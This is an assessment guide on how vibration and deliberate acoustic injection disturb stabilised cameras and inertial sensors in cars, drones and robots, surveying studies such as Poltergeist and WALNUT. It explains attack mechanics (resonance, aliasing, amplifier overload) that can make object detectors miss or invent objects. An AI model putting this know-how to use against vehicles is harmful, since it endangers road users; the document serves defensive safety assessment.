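# Camera perception in autonomous vehicles and robots under acoustic and vibration interference

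## How a camera-based perception system works

Autonomous vehicles, drones and mobile robots use cameras to find the objects around them, and some also use cameras to work out their own position. One program turns the images into a list of objects, and other programs use that list to steer, brake or fly. This process depends on a steady image. Engines, rotors and rough ground shake lenses and mounts, and sound of the right pitch can disturb the small motion sensors that many cameras use to stabilize the image. The image then blurs or shifts, and the software may miss a pedestrian or detect one that isn't there. Engineers have long dealt with unintended vibration, and security researchers have more recently shown that a person can cause the same problems on purpose.

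### One frame, from light to decision

The lens of a forward-facing car camera focuses light from the road onto an image sensor, a chip with one light-sensitive cell for each pixel. The cells collect light for a short interval called the exposure time, and the electronics then convert the charge in each cell into a number. The exposure is longer at night than in sunlight. Anything that moves across the image during the exposure spreads its light over several cells in a row, which causes motion blur.

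A simple formula gives the size of the smear. *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025), a paper on vehicles that share their sensor data, states it for motion parallel to the image plane:

blur in pixels = (v × e × r) / (z × u)

An object moving across the camera's view blurs over about v e r / (z u) pixels, where v is its speed, e the exposure time, r the focal length of the lens, z the distance to the object and u the width of one pixel. For example, with a 6 mm lens and pixels 3 micrometres wide, an object 20 metres away that crosses the view at 10 metres per second blurs over 10 pixels in a 10-millisecond exposure and 5 pixels in a 5-millisecond exposure. Cameras need longer exposures in the dark, so the same movement causes more blur at night.

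Many automotive image sensors take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them into one image that shows both shadow and glare. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the security of vehicle image processing, warns that the merging can leave artefacts on fast-moving objects. Because such a camera has several exposure times, an assessor needs the longest single exposure as well as the total. Many sensors also have a rolling shutter, which reads out the rows one after another, so movement during the read-out bends straight edges.

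The finished image goes to the object detector, usually a neural network trained on many labelled pictures. For each object, the detector outputs a box, a label such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score. The system discards boxes that score below a threshold. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame and estimates how each object moves. In *Banshee*, a study of drones that follow a moving target, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) point out that all common types of tracker assume objects move smoothly between frames. A sudden jump of the whole picture breaks that assumption even if every frame is sharp.

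Few self-driving vehicles depend on a single camera. According to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), Tesla's cars carry 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, whereas Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi combines 13 cameras with four lidar units and six radars. Sensor fusion combines the data from these sensors, and the stage at which it does so determines how far the effects of a bad image can spread. Early fusion merges raw data, and mid-level fusion merges features extracted from that data. In both designs, a disturbance in one sensor's data can enter the representation that all the sensors share. Late fusion merges only the sensors' separate conclusions, so the lidar can still detect an obstacle in a lane that looks empty in the camera image. However, Gupta and Passerone note that late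 fusion loses some of the benefit of joint reasoning.

In the last stage before the vehicle moves, the planner computes a short path through free space as a series of points, each with a speed and direction. The controls then convert the path into throttle, steering and braking. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls perception the foundation of planning and control. In a system with separate perception and planning stages, the planner works from the object list, not the image, so its path doesn't account for any object missing from the list.

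Some vehicles use an end-to-end system, in which a single model turns camera images into driving commands. *AD2*, by Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, tested several such systems in a driving simulator under three disturbances, one of which was a blur of the kind that sound waves can induce. An end-to-end system may not produce a list of detected objects, in which case an assessor has to judge the driving itself.

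### Three kinds of image stabiliser

A stabiliser cancels camera shake. One kind moves a part inside the camera, another shifts the recorded picture, and a third moves the whole camera.

An optical stabiliser moves the lens or the image sensor. Apple's support note *Exposure to vibrations, like those generated by high-powered motorcycle engines* explains that a gyroscope senses the camera's movement and the lens moves according to the gyroscope's angle. *Control Design and Digital Implementation*, an engineering paper on phone cameras, specifies that the lens must move exactly opposite to the camera so that it stays motionless relative to the ground. In a typical design, an accelerometer and a gyroscope measure the camera's movement, and another sensor measures the position of the moving part. *Design and Implementation of a Low-Noise Analog Front-End Circuit* describes how a controller continuously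 compares the two measurements and moves the part to the correct position.

This kind of stabiliser works while the camera is gathering light, so it can prevent blur within a single exposure. *A Survey of Practical Design Considerations of Optical Imaging Stabilization Systems*, which deals with small drones, describes this as its main advantage over software. The survey also says that the moving parts alter the camera's optical parameters and that adding such a stabiliser to an existing camera is very hard. Google's *Fused Video Stabilization on the Pixel 2 and Pixel 2 XL* (2017) says that optical stabilisation cannot correct rotation within the picture plane and sometimes leaves the edges of a video wobbling like jelly while the centre stays still.

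Stabilisation also has a limited working range. One experiment in the drone survey shook a stabilised camera at 6 to 12 cycles per second, about the pace of an unsteady hand. Sound causes much faster vibration. *Giving AI a Headache* (2026), a study of sound directed at cameras, argues that stabilisers cannot correct such vibration because they were not designed to.

An electronic stabiliser works on the recorded video and leaves the optics alone. *Deep Online Fused Video Stabilization* (2021) describes the usual steps as estimating the camera's motion, smoothing that path, and warping each frame to fit the smoothed path. *Steadiface* (2019), a paper on phone video, distinguishes methods that estimate motion by following features in the images from methods that read a gyroscope. The stabiliser in *GaVS* (2025) reached about the same stability without a gyroscope as an established method did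 with one, so image-based methods are not necessarily inferior. A data sheet that lists only "electronic stabilisation" therefore doesn't show whether the system uses inertial sensors, and an assessor has to ask the supplier.

The third kind is the gimbal, a motorised mount that turns the whole camera. It is standard on drones that film or follow a target. Li and colleagues describe the usual three-axis form, in which the motors sit on the drone's body, a gyroscope sits in the camera housing, and a feedback loop keeps the camera pointing the same way while the drone tilts.

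Optical stabilisers and gimbals normally rely on inertial sensors, but electronic stabilisers do so only in some designs. Some cameras combine optical and electronic stabilisation. Google's phones, for example, run them at the same time and use the gyroscope signal in each, so one false reading could cause errors in both.

It is less certain how many road vehicles have stabilised cameras. In *Poltergeist*, the first paper to use sound to mislead an object detector through the stabiliser, Ji, Cheng and colleagues state that stabilisers with inertial sensors are common in autonomous vehicles, phones and sports cameras. They cite one source for this, and Li and colleagues' comparison of earlier attacks lists their test device as a smartphone. An assessor should start from the camera's actual design. A camera without a stabiliser avoids this fault, though its lens and mount can still shake.

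### Why a false correction blurs the picture

Suppose that real camera movement would shift the image across the sensor by an amount m during the exposure, and that the inertial sensor reports movement that would cause a shift s. The stabiliser adds the opposite of what the sensor reports. The shift that remains is

m − s

When the motion sensor is accurate, its reading s equals the camera's true motion m, and no uncorrected motion remains. When the camera is still but the sensor registers movement, m is zero and the remainder is −s. The stabiliser moves the lens to cancel a movement that never happened, so the image slides across the image sensor during the exposure. Each cell then collects light from a string of neighbouring points in the scene, which causes the same smear as real shaking. Ji and colleagues base their attack model on this relation, with a compensating motion equal and opposite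 to the false one.

A gimbal turns the camera itself, so a false movement blurs the frame if it is fast and moves the whole view if it is slow. An electronic stabiliser that reads a gyroscope works on frames that are already complete, so false readings make it shift or bend a sharp picture. This can put an object in the wrong place without smearing it.

### How a suspended mass senses motion

The inertial sensors in cameras are almost always MEMS chips, which have microscopic moving parts. An accelerometer contains a small mass on springs. When the chip speeds up, the mass lags behind, as a passenger sinks back into the seat of an accelerating car. The lag changes the gap between the mass and nearby fixed electrodes, which changes the capacitance, and a circuit converts that change into an acceleration reading. Under a steady acceleration a, a mass m on a spring of stiffness k moves by m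 × a / k, so stiffer springs give smaller movements.

A gyroscope has to detect turning, which does not push a resting mass in any useful way. The designers therefore keep the mass moving. Electrodes drive it to and fro along one line at a constant rate, and a second set of electrodes watches for movement at right angles to that line. While the chip does not rotate, there is none. When it rotates, the Coriolis effect deflects the moving mass sideways, as it would a person who tries to walk straight outwards on a turning roundabout. Gill, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of MEMS Vibrating Gyroscopes and Their Reliability Issues*, give the force as

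F = −2 × m × Ω × (speed of the driven mass)

where Ω is the rate of rotation. The sideways force grows in step with the rotation, so the size of the sideways movement measures the rate. The parts are very small. An early gyroscope of this type, which Gill and colleagues describe, had a moving structure of 350 by 500 micrometres, less than a pinhead.

In both chips, the circuit measures only the position of the mass, so anything that displaces the mass looks like motion. Gill and colleagues list external vibration among the reliability problems of these gyroscopes, along with heat and manufacturing flaws. Sound can also shake the mass, most strongly near the mass's natural frequency (resonance). Because the circuit samples the position only at intervals, fast shaking can look like slow, plausible movement (aliasing). The output of a stationary chip then indicates that it is turning. Causing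 this deliberately is called acoustic injection.

### Hiding, creating and altering errors

Ji and colleagues sort object detector errors into three types, and most later work uses their terms. In a hiding error, the detector misses a real object. For example, a car stopped ahead appears as a smear in the image and is missing from the object list, so the planner maintains the vehicle's speed. In a creating error, the detector reports an object that does not exist, such as a person in an empty lane, and the vehicle brakes hard in front of the traffic behind it. In an altering error, the detector gives a real object the wrong label, as in Ji and colleagues' example of a person labeled as a fire hydrant. The vehicle may still avoid the spot, but a planner that treats the person as a stationary object will leave no room for them to step into the road.

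Blur can cause all three types of error because it changes an object's outline, size and colour, which detectors depend on. In a first trial, Ji and colleagues produced errors of each type just by applying a photo editor's blur filters to road images. They define the types as an attacker's aims, but the names also apply when the cause is accidental, such as a loose bracket. Detectors sometimes make these errors on sharp images too, so the relevant measure is the increase in errors under vibration.

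### Natural vibration and deliberate interference

Natural vibration comes from the machine and its surroundings, such as the road surface, the engine, a drone's rotors or the footfall of a walking robot. It is unintentional and present for much of the machine's working life. Apple warns in a support note that high-powered motorcycle engines send strong vibration through the chassis and handlebars, and that long exposure can degrade the stabiliser and autofocus of a phone mounted on the handlebars. Apple expects less vibration from mopeds, scooters and drones but still advises a damping mount. The wear remains after the vibration stops, so a camera with a worn stabiliser may later take poor images even on a smooth road.

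In deliberate interference, an attacker can choose the pitch, loudness and timing of the sound. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who watches the drone throughout and times the sound so that the tracker switches to another person nearby. Attacks can also target systems other than the camera. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, includes among its 20 attack methods a form of acoustic spoofing that misleads localisation and control and could push a vehicle off its path.

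An assessor must cover both natural vibration and deliberate attacks because they reach the same parts and cause the same errors, but evidence about one is of little use in assessing the other. Engineers can record natural vibration on the road and estimate how often it reaches a harmful level. An attack has no such frequency because it depends on whether someone wants to carry it out and can, so the assessor rates its difficulty instead. A camera that has passed a shaking test at the frequencies of a rough road may never have been exposed to sound close to the natural frequency of its gyroscope. *Giving AI a Headache* claims that camera developers have made no attempt to examine the wider range of frequencies that such attacks can use. This broad claim is hard to check from outside the industry, but a buyer can ask a supplier. Gupta and Passerone treat bad weather and poor light as conditions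 that can amplify or mask an attack, and it seems reasonable to treat vibration the same way, because a camera that already shakes on its mount can tolerate less additional motion, and its operator can easily blame the shaking for blur caused by an attack.

The assessor first lists the ways sound and vibration can reach the camera, then calculates the resulting false motion and blur, and measures how many errors the object detector makes on such images. Gimbal cameras, target tracking and robot navigation need a separate check because they can fail even when every frame is sharp. The assessor then determines whether a perception error leads to a collision and, for deliberate interference, how feasible the attack is. The assessor needs these results to choose suitable protections, plan the tests and decide how many are enough, and write the safety case, the structured argument that the machine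 is acceptably safe for its stated use.

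## List the ways sound and vibration reach the camera

An assessor first lists every part through which vibration could disturb a product's images. Each camera needs its own entry, because cameras in the same product can differ. For example, Apple fits optical stabilisers to the iPhone 11 and later models, but not to their ultra-wide cameras. For each camera, the assessor then traces the vibration from its source to the part that moves, and from there to the image or the controls. The known cases follow five paths.

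| Path | What the vibration moves | What goes wrong | What to ask the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensor to stabiliser | The small mass inside a gyroscope or accelerometer | The stabiliser corrects for motion that never happened | Does any stabiliser, optical or electronic, read an inertial sensor, and at what sampling rate? |
| Inertial sensor to gimbal | The same kind of mass, in the gimbal's gyroscope | The motors turn the whole camera | Where does the gyroscope sit, and what filters its signal? |
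| Loose lens or autofocus part | The lens on its springs | The image shifts, blurs or loses focus | Can the lens or image sensor move, and does anything lock it in place? |
| Mount or housing | The bracket or the whole camera | The view shakes, or the lens slowly works loose | At what frequencies does the bracket resonate, and what secures the lens? |
| Inertial sensor to navigation software | The mass in the machine's motion sensor | The estimate of position or tilt is wrong, even if the images are sharp | Which programs read this sensor? |

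The assessor marks each path as absent, closed or open. Marking a path closed requires a document or a measurement, such as a drawing of the lens assembly or a bench test. If a data sheet doesn't mention a stabiliser, the path stays open until the supplier confirms that the camera doesn't have one.

Sources of vibration include the engine, wheels, rotors, wind and the machine's own loudspeakers. *Poltergeist*, by Ji and colleagues, considers an attacker who could send sound from a loudspeaker at the roadside, one attached to the vehicle, or one already in the vehicle that the attacker has taken over. Loudspeakers on or in the vehicle can send vibration through its structure, which often carries much more sound energy than air does, according to *Side Eye*, by Long, Naghavi and colleagues (2023).

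### Paths through an inertial sensor

Phones provide good evidence that ordinary sound reaches a stabiliser's gyroscope. In *Your Camera Can Hear You*, Ji, Wang and Zhang (2026) played speech through phones' own loudspeakers and looked for it in the gyroscope readings that the camera software collects for stabilisation. The vibration travelled through the phone's frame and circuit board to the gyroscope. Of the 50 Android phones they examined, 37 gave these readings to any app with camera permission. On the six phones with the fastest readings, a speech recogniser using only the gyroscope data got 52.1% of the words right on average. The results show that the stabiliser's input contains the sound, but the study was about eavesdropping and didn't measure how far the lens or picture moved in response.

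They also found that the camera software and ordinary apps read the same gyroscope. On all six phones, every reading delivered to an ordinary app matched one in the camera's data to within 100 nanoseconds. Other machines may share sensors in the same way, so an assessor should draw each inertial sensor once in the diagram and connect it to every program that reads it. The diagram could then show one disturbed chip on both the stabiliser path and the navigation path.

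The sampling rate needs a separate question because it determines which vibrations alias into slow, false motion. Phones with the same generation of processor supplied between 400 and 1,000 readings per second, so the rate can't be inferred from the chip's name. Signal strength can also depend on direction. On one phone, speech was about 19 decibels above the sensor's noise on one axis but only about 3 decibels above it on another, so a test that recorded only the weaker axis would have found almost nothing.

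Apple recommends a gimbal as an alternative to a damping mount for phones on small vehicles and drones. A gimbal can protect the lens system from vibration, but its own gyroscope adds another inertial sensor to the system.

Sound can also disturb a machine's navigation without affecting its camera. *Poltergeist*, by Ji and colleagues, cites a 2015 experiment in which Son and others used sound to disrupt a drone's gyroscope and make the drone crash. Some navigation software combines images with inertial readings, so disrupted readings can make it miscalculate where the camera was when it took an image, even if the image is sharp.

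### Loose lenses and autofocus parts

An autofocus lens has to move, so it hangs on springs or fine wires, and a coil and a magnet drive it. Many optical stabilisers suspend the lens in a similar way. Sound can shake such a lens directly, without first causing a false sensor reading.

Sound can reach a camera through the surface it rests on. Long and colleagues set ten phones on a desk beside a loudspeaker playing spoken digits. The sound travelled through the desk and moved the phones' lenses, and the researchers recovered it from slight distortions in the video. The lenses moved even though the recording app had switched off optical stabilisation, electronic stabilisation and autofocus, so disabling these functions doesn't prevent this movement.

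In another test, the researchers used a magnet to hold the lens still. They filmed a scene 10 centimetres away while a steady low tone played. The image shifted by about 8 pixels when the lens was free and by less than 1 pixel when the magnet held it. Two formulas explain the difference:

image shift when the whole camera moves sideways = A × f / d

image shift when only the lens moves sideways = A × (1 + f / d)

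Here A is the distance moved, f the focal length and d the distance to the scene. With a 5 mm lens and a scene 10 centimetres away, moving the whole camera sideways shifts the image by A/20, while moving only the lens shifts it by slightly more than A. At 20 metres, moving the whole camera shifts the image by only A/4,000, but moving the lens still shifts it by about A. Cameras used for driving mostly view distant objects, so a few micrometres of sideways lens movement shift the image far more than the same movement of the whole camera.

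The distortions became detectable when the sound exceeded about 60 decibels, roughly the level of conversation. They grew with the volume up to about 90 decibels, when the lens was close to the limit of its travel. Distance along the desk had little effect. On a glass desk with loud playback, the researchers' software identified the spoken digit in 67.6% of recordings with the phone 10 centimetres from the loudspeaker and in 64.1% at 110 centimetres. On a wooden desk, it identified the digit more often at 130 centimetres (69.5%) than at 10 centimetres (57.6%). An assessor therefore can't rule out a source of vibration just because it is at the far end of the same structure. Long and colleagues didn't run an object detector on the videos, so their study shows that everyday sound moves lenses but not that it causes detection errors.

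Strong vibration overpowers the magnetic force holding an autofocus lens, so the lens shakes freely and the frames blur or wobble, according to *Auto/Fixed Focus*, a guide from the robot camera maker Luxonis. Luxonis recommends fixed-focus cameras for drones, lawn mowers, heavy machinery and Harley-Davidson motorcycles. In *Easy way to integrate AI with ArduPilot?*, a guide to using Luxonis cameras on drones, a developer reports that the colour camera had trouble focusing under high vibration and that Luxonis was preparing a fixed-focus version in response.

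Wheeled robots can have the same problem. In *auto focus camera vibration*, a thread on Luxonis's forum, a user describes a robot whose camera was manually focused on a surface about 10 centimetres away, with autofocus off. The image was sharp when the robot stood still and went out of focus when it drove. This is a single unverified report, but it fits Long and colleagues' finding that a lens can move when its autofocus is off. In another thread, tinducvo asked where in robotics a consumer-grade autofocus lens would be acceptable. Someone suggested slow electric rovers on smooth floors, or robots that don't move.

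Repeated vibration can also cause lasting damage. Apple has warned that mounting a phone on a motorcycle can damage closed-loop autofocus, which uses magnetic sensors to measure the effects of gravity and vibration and correct the lens position (Android Authority, 2021). Apple also advises against regular long periods of use on smaller vehicles, but it doesn't give a vibration level or a number of hours, so the warning can't serve as a service limit. An operator can instead check for damage by photographing a test chart when the camera is new and comparing later images of the chart with that photo.

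### Mounts and housings

A camera without moving parts can still shake on its bracket. At driving distances, a small sideways movement hardly shifts the image, but a small rotation shifts it by approximately the focal length multiplied by the angle, however far away the scene is. An assessor should therefore check how much a mount rotates as well as how far it moves.

An unstable mount can also make a camera lose focus gradually. In its *Troubleshooting guide for focus*, the security-camera maker Axis attributes such problems in fixed cameras to strong wind, passing heavy vehicles and unstable mounts. If a restart improves the focus, Axis considers vibration the most likely cause and suggests checking whether the problem gets worse in strong wind. Roadside cameras face the same conditions, so their operators could use the same checks.

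A screw-in lens can also work loose from its holder. Commonlands' *Automotive and Mobile Robotics Lenses*, a supplier's product page, recommends locking the thread against road vibration and impacts from warehouse floors. The supplier adds that the glass elements inside the lens and the camera module's mounting must also stay in place, so it tests assembled lenses. An assessor should check whether a test report covers the complete camera on its bracket or only the lens.

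### The Los Alamos webcam experiment

*Giving AI a Headache*, a June 2026 paper led from Los Alamos National Laboratory, tested a camera that has no stabiliser. The researchers fixed a business webcam rigidly to a loudspeaker and pointed it at a monitor, which showed 100 pictures from COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, one at a time. The webcam filmed each picture in three-second clips, some in silence and others while the loudspeaker played a continuous low tone. The researchers cropped the clips to the picture and ran the object detector YOLO11 on the frames.

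Most tones had little effect. But in two narrow bands below 200 Hz, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% compared with the silent clips, and the detector's average confidence fell by over 7%. It is unclear from the text whether these are relative falls or percentage points.

Their detection rate is the share of the detector's outputs with a confidence of at least 0.5, not the share of real objects it found. An object that disappears completely produces no output and isn't counted, so the rate can understate hiding errors. A confident detection of something that isn't there raises the rate.

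The researchers give examples of several kinds of error but don't count them. In one clip, the detector missed some bowls and a cup. In another, it lost a group of zebras and labelled part of the road as a person. They also show a traffic light labelled as a person, which they class as a spurious detection but this report would call an altering error.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the webcam moved. The researchers suggest the light autofocus lens in one passage and resonance of the housing in another. They could have tested this by holding the lens still, as Long and colleagues did. If the lens was responsible, road vehicle cameras with fixed lenses should be much less affected. The loudspeaker may also have contributed, because the researchers kept its electrical input constant, which doesn't produce equal movement at every pitch. The monitor was also close to the camera, so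 any sideways movement of the housing would shift the image more than it would with a distant road scene.

The webcam was attached to the loudspeaker, so vibration passed into it through solid contact. The researchers argue that low tones travel further and bend around obstacles better than the ultrasound used in earlier attacks. This is true of sound in general, but they never separated the camera from the loudspeaker, so the experiment provides no evidence about range.

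Vibration also moves a camera more easily through direct contact than through the air. At 200 Hz, a sound wave in air is about 1.7 metres long, so the pressure is nearly the same on all sides of a webcam a few centimetres wide and mostly squeezes the camera rather than pushing it. Larger panels, such as a windscreen, could pick up low-frequency sound and pass it on to a camera, but the researchers didn't test one. They call the attack hardware-agnostic, although they tested only one camera model. The result is more useful as evidence about engines, motors and loudspeakers attached to the same structure as a camera.

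### Which driving cameras have moving parts

In 2021, Ji and colleagues concluded in *Poltergeist* that "it's not clear what products today are at risk". Their only cited source for stabilisers in autonomous vehicles was a Honeywell page about inertial sensors, and they tested a phone mounted in a car instead of the car's own camera. Supplier documents now answer part of the question.

Most driving cameras appear to have a fixed-focus lens. Avantier, a lens supplier, calls fixed-focus lenses the "dominant choice for vehicle-mounted cameras". In May 2024, Sheba Microsystems, a Canadian chip company, launched what it described as the world's first autofocus automotive camera. Its chief executive said the industry had lacked an autofocus mechanism reliable enough for cars. Both companies have products to sell, but their accounts agree. *Automotive Cameras*, from the independent analyst firm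 TechInsights, adds that earlier attempts to provide zoom in car cameras hadn't succeeded.

Sheba's autofocus camera keeps the lens still and moves the image sensor, which weighs only 2 to 3% as much as the lens. The company says that the mechanism has passed vibration and shock tests but doesn't give the test levels. AutoSens, an automotive imaging conference, describes a comparison with a fixed-focus camera that had the same image sensor and lens. Sheba's camera stayed sharper across a range of temperatures, but the comparison didn't test vibration. Sheba offered the camera only as evaluation kits for carmakers and their main suppliers. If a carmaker adopts it, sound and vibration could reach that model's camera through the moving sensor.

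The evidence on optical stabilisers is weaker, because a fixed-focus camera could still have a part that moves sideways. MarketPublishers' *Global OIS Camera Modules Market Growth 2026-2032* (2026) includes automotive cameras among the uses of optical-stabiliser modules, but that category doesn't identify any car that has one. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Tesla's Eye' Captivates... Samsung Electro-Mechanics and LG Innotek Compete in Camera Module*, the two suppliers competing for Tesla's camera orders also make autofocus and optical stabilisation. This shows that they can build these features for phones, but not whether they put them in cars. Optical stabilisers therefore seem uncommon in driving cameras, but only the supplier can rule one out for a given model.

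None of these documents shows whether any driving camera has electronic stabilisation, which uses a gyroscope to shift or warp frames. A teardown won't reveal it because it needs no moving parts. An assessor should ask both the camera supplier and the developer of the perception software, since either could add it. Phones and action cameras that an operator installs in a vehicle need their own entries because many have stabilisers.

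### Inventories for a car, a drone and a wheeled robot

The three machines below are hypothetical, but their parts are typical. The car has eight fixed-focus cameras and a central motion sensor. The drone carries one autofocus camera on a gimbal and two fixed-focus navigation cameras on its body. The warehouse robot has an autofocus camera on a mast and uses an inertial sensor to help track its position.

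| Path | Car | Drone | Wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensor to stabiliser | Optical: closed by the supplier's drawings. Electronic: open, no answer yet | Open: the video software reads a gyroscope | Absent: the supplier confirms that there is no stabiliser |
| Inertial sensor to gimbal | Absent | Open: the gimbal has its own gyroscope | Absent |
| Loose lens or autofocus part | Closed: drawings show fixed lenses and image sensors | Gimbal camera: open. Navigation cameras: closed | Open: autofocus is off, but nothing locks the lens |
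| Mount or housing | Open: windscreen bracket and door mirrors | Open: rotor vibration through the frame | Open: the mast sways, and the wheels cross floor joints |
| Inertial sensor to navigation software | Open: the motion sensor feeds the position estimate | Open: flight control and visual odometry share a gyroscope | Open: the inertial sensor corrects the wheel measurements |

For the car, a written answer about electronic stabilisation could settle one of the three open paths. Testing the brackets will take longer, because a camera behind the windscreen and one in a door mirror are mounted on different structures and may resonate at different frequencies.

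The drone has the most open paths, and the assessor needs to find out how many gyroscopes they involve. If the video software uses the flight controller's gyroscope, disturbing that one chip could both distort the picture and disrupt the flight. If it uses the gimbal's gyroscope, disturbing that chip could affect both the picture and where the camera points.

The robot moves slowly over a fairly smooth floor, so an autofocus lens may be acceptable. However, the robot's warning loudspeaker is bolted to the same frame as the mast and sounds whenever the robot reverses, which is also when it most needs to detect a person behind it. The assessor should record images with the loudspeaker on and off before deciding whether the loose autofocus lens is acceptable.

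## Work out the false motion and the blur it causes

For each open path in the inventory that runs through an inertial sensor, the assessor needs to know the largest false motion the sensor could output and how many pixels that motion would smear the image during one exposure. The false motion has to be measured, because it depends on the mechanics and electronics of the particular chip. The smear can then be calculated with short formulas that need little more than the focal length and the exposure time.

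### Resonance of the sensing mass

A mass on springs has a natural frequency, the rate at which it swings after a single push. For a mass m on springs of stiffness k, this is

natural frequency = √(k / m) / (2π)

Sound at this frequency pushes the mass in step with its own swing, so each push adds to the one before. The swing grows until it loses as much energy in each cycle as the sound adds. The quality factor, Q, is the ratio of the movement at resonance to the movement that a steady push of the same strength would cause.

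In a hypothetical sensor with a Q of 100, a tone at the natural frequency moves the mass 100 times as far as a steady push of the same strength would. A tone 1% higher or lower moves it about 45 times as far, and a tone 5% away about 10 times. At twice the natural frequency, the mass moves only a third as far. Such a sensor can be barely affected by loud noise at most pitches and still give badly wrong readings in one narrow band.

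Ji and colleagues tested a phone with white noise, speech and tones of various pitches, all as loud as their attack signal. These sounds barely changed the gyroscope's readings, while the attack signal produced a large false rotation. The traces of speech in the eavesdropping experiments may likewise be far too weak to move a lens noticeably.

Designers can't simply remove the resonance. Stiffer springs raise the natural frequency, but doubling that frequency leaves the circuit only a quarter of the movement to measure. Gyroscopes pose a further difficulty because designers usually drive the mass at or near its natural frequency to get a large swing for little power. The mass often resonates at a similar frequency in the sideways direction, where the chip measures the tiny Coriolis movement.

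Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018) report in *Injected and Delivered* that accelerometers usually resonate at frequencies people can hear, while gyroscopes often resonate at higher ones. People near the machine may therefore not hear the sound that makes a gyroscope register false rotation.

### How fast shaking becomes slow, false motion

The signal from the vibrating mass passes through the chip's electronics before it reaches a stabiliser. An amplifier strengthens the signal, a low-pass filter weakens its fast parts, and a converter samples the result at regular intervals. Resonant vibration is much faster than any movement the chip should report, but the filter doesn't remove it completely, so some of it reaches the converter.

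The converter then takes too few samples to follow it. Any vibration faster than half the sampling rate shows up as a slower one, with the frequency

f_alias = |f − n × f_s|

where f is the frequency of the vibration, f_s the sampling rate, and n the whole number that makes the result smallest. Suppose that a sensor takes 100 readings a second and its mass vibrates 2,001 times a second. The nearest multiple of 100 is 2,000, so n is 20 and the alias is 1 cycle per second. Between two readings the mass completes 20.01 swings, so each reading catches it a hundredth of a swing further on. The string of readings looks like a slow rocking motion that takes one second. At exactly 2,000 vibrations a second, every reading would catch the mass at the same point of its swing, and the sensor would report a constant motion.

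A constant false reading is hard to maintain because sampling clocks drift. If the sensor in the example speeds up from 100 to 100.01 readings a second, the nearest multiple becomes 2,000.2, and the alias falls from 1 cycle per second to 0.8. The alias shifts by 20 times the change in sampling rate because n is 20. Tu and colleagues proved this relation and observed the frequency of the false rotation drift when they played a fixed tone to a stationary phone.

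For a camera, a slow alias is almost as bad as a constant one. A reading that swings once a second hardly changes during a 10-millisecond exposure, so the stabiliser responds as if to a steady rotation. The blur varies from frame to frame because the reading's magnitude is above half its peak for two-thirds of the time and close to zero twice in every swing. An assessor who takes a single test picture could catch a sharp frame and conclude that the sound has no effect.

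Sound can also produce a constant reading without aliasing, by overloading the amplifier. If the signal should swing between +10 and −10 but the amplifier cuts off everything above +6, the troughs outweigh the peaks and the average drops to about −0.8. The filter removes the fast swing but lets the average through, so the sensor reports a steady motion in one direction, however well its filter and clock perform.

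### What sound has done to real sensors

Most of this research builds on *Rocking Drones* (2015), in which Son and colleagues crashed a drone with sound. Barua and Al Faruque (2022) write in *Sensor Security* that sound at the gyroscope's resonant frequency made the drone uncontrollable, but the attacker could not choose the motion that the gyroscope reported.

In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues studied accelerometers instead of gyroscopes, and asked whether an attacker could choose the reading. They tested two units each of 20 models from five manufacturers, including chips for phones, fitness trackers, medical implants and cars. Each chip sat on a table in a soundproofed chamber, with a loudspeaker hanging 10 centimetres above it so that vibration could reach the chip only through the air. The loudspeaker played a series of tones at about 110 decibels, roughly as loud as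 a chainsaw, and the researchers took 256 readings per tone. They counted a model as affected if the average or the spread of its readings changed by at least 0.1 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity.

Fifteen of the 20 chip models gave fluctuating false readings, which Trippel and colleagues attributed to weak filters, and 13 gave shifted readings, which they attributed to overloaded amplifiers. Only three models showed neither fault, and most of those chips were larger than the affected ones. The two units of each model behaved alike, so a test on one chip is a good guide to how others of its model behave.

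The researchers then shaped the sound so that the sensor's readings, plotted over time, spelled the word "WALNUT". When this control relied on aliasing, it lasted one to two seconds on chips with irregular sampling and up to 30 seconds on chips with precise sampling. It had no time limit when it relied on an overloaded amplifier.

The results for road vehicles are more reassuring than the totals for all 20 models. Five models, all from one manufacturer, were listed for automotive use. Three of them were unaffected, and the other two showed at most 0.15 g of false acceleration, against 7.9 g for the worst chip in the test. However, a chip from another manufacturer, listed for car alarms and hill-start assistance, reached 1.3 g. An assessor therefore needs the exact part number, because chips used in cars differ widely in how much they are affected.

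The housing around a chip also affects how much false motion it produces. Trippel and colleagues found the same accelerometer model in two different phones. The false acceleration reached 1.9 g on the bare chip, about the same in one phone, and only 0.4 g in the other. A bench test of the bare chip can therefore overstate the false motion in a finished camera, and a result from one product may not hold for another.

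They also tested whether true and false motion interfere with each other by shaking an accelerometer on a vibrating platform while playing a tone. The readings were the sum of the two motions. A stabiliser would therefore cancel the true motion and add the false motion as an error. Driving over a rough road does not hide or weaken the false motion, as long as the combined motion stays within the sensor's range.

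The US government's emergency response team for industrial control systems, ICS-CERT, responded to the findings in March 2017 with a public alert about design flaws in MEMS accelerometers.

Tu and colleagues moved from bare chips to complete products and included gyroscopes. They had no access to the sensors inside the products, so they judged the effect from outside. Sound affected 23 of the 25 devices, and the researchers could control the behaviour of 17. They made the motors of self-balancing scooters run, turned the view in virtual-reality headsets and gave a phone's map application a false heading. Counting only those 17 devices would underestimate the risk to a camera. Turning a scooter left requires control over the direction of the false motion, but a reading that fluctuates in no chosen direction is enough to blur an image.

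A 2025 survey by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, also titled *SoK*, places these faults in a general scheme covering many kinds of sensors. It calls the sensors' weaknesses "out-of-band", meaning that a sensor responds to something outside the signals it was designed to measure. In one class, the disturbance is of the right physical kind but too strong or too fast. In the other, it is of a different kind, such as sound acting on a motion sensor. Acoustic injection combines both classes, because sound first moves a part that should respond only to motion, and the resulting signal is then too fast for the converter or too strong for the amplifier. Repairing one component can therefore leave the sensor vulnerable through another.

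Xiao and colleagues also examined whether the rest of the machine compensates for a sensor that gives false readings. They concluded that neither feedback control, sensor fusion nor machine-learning perception software gives complete protection.

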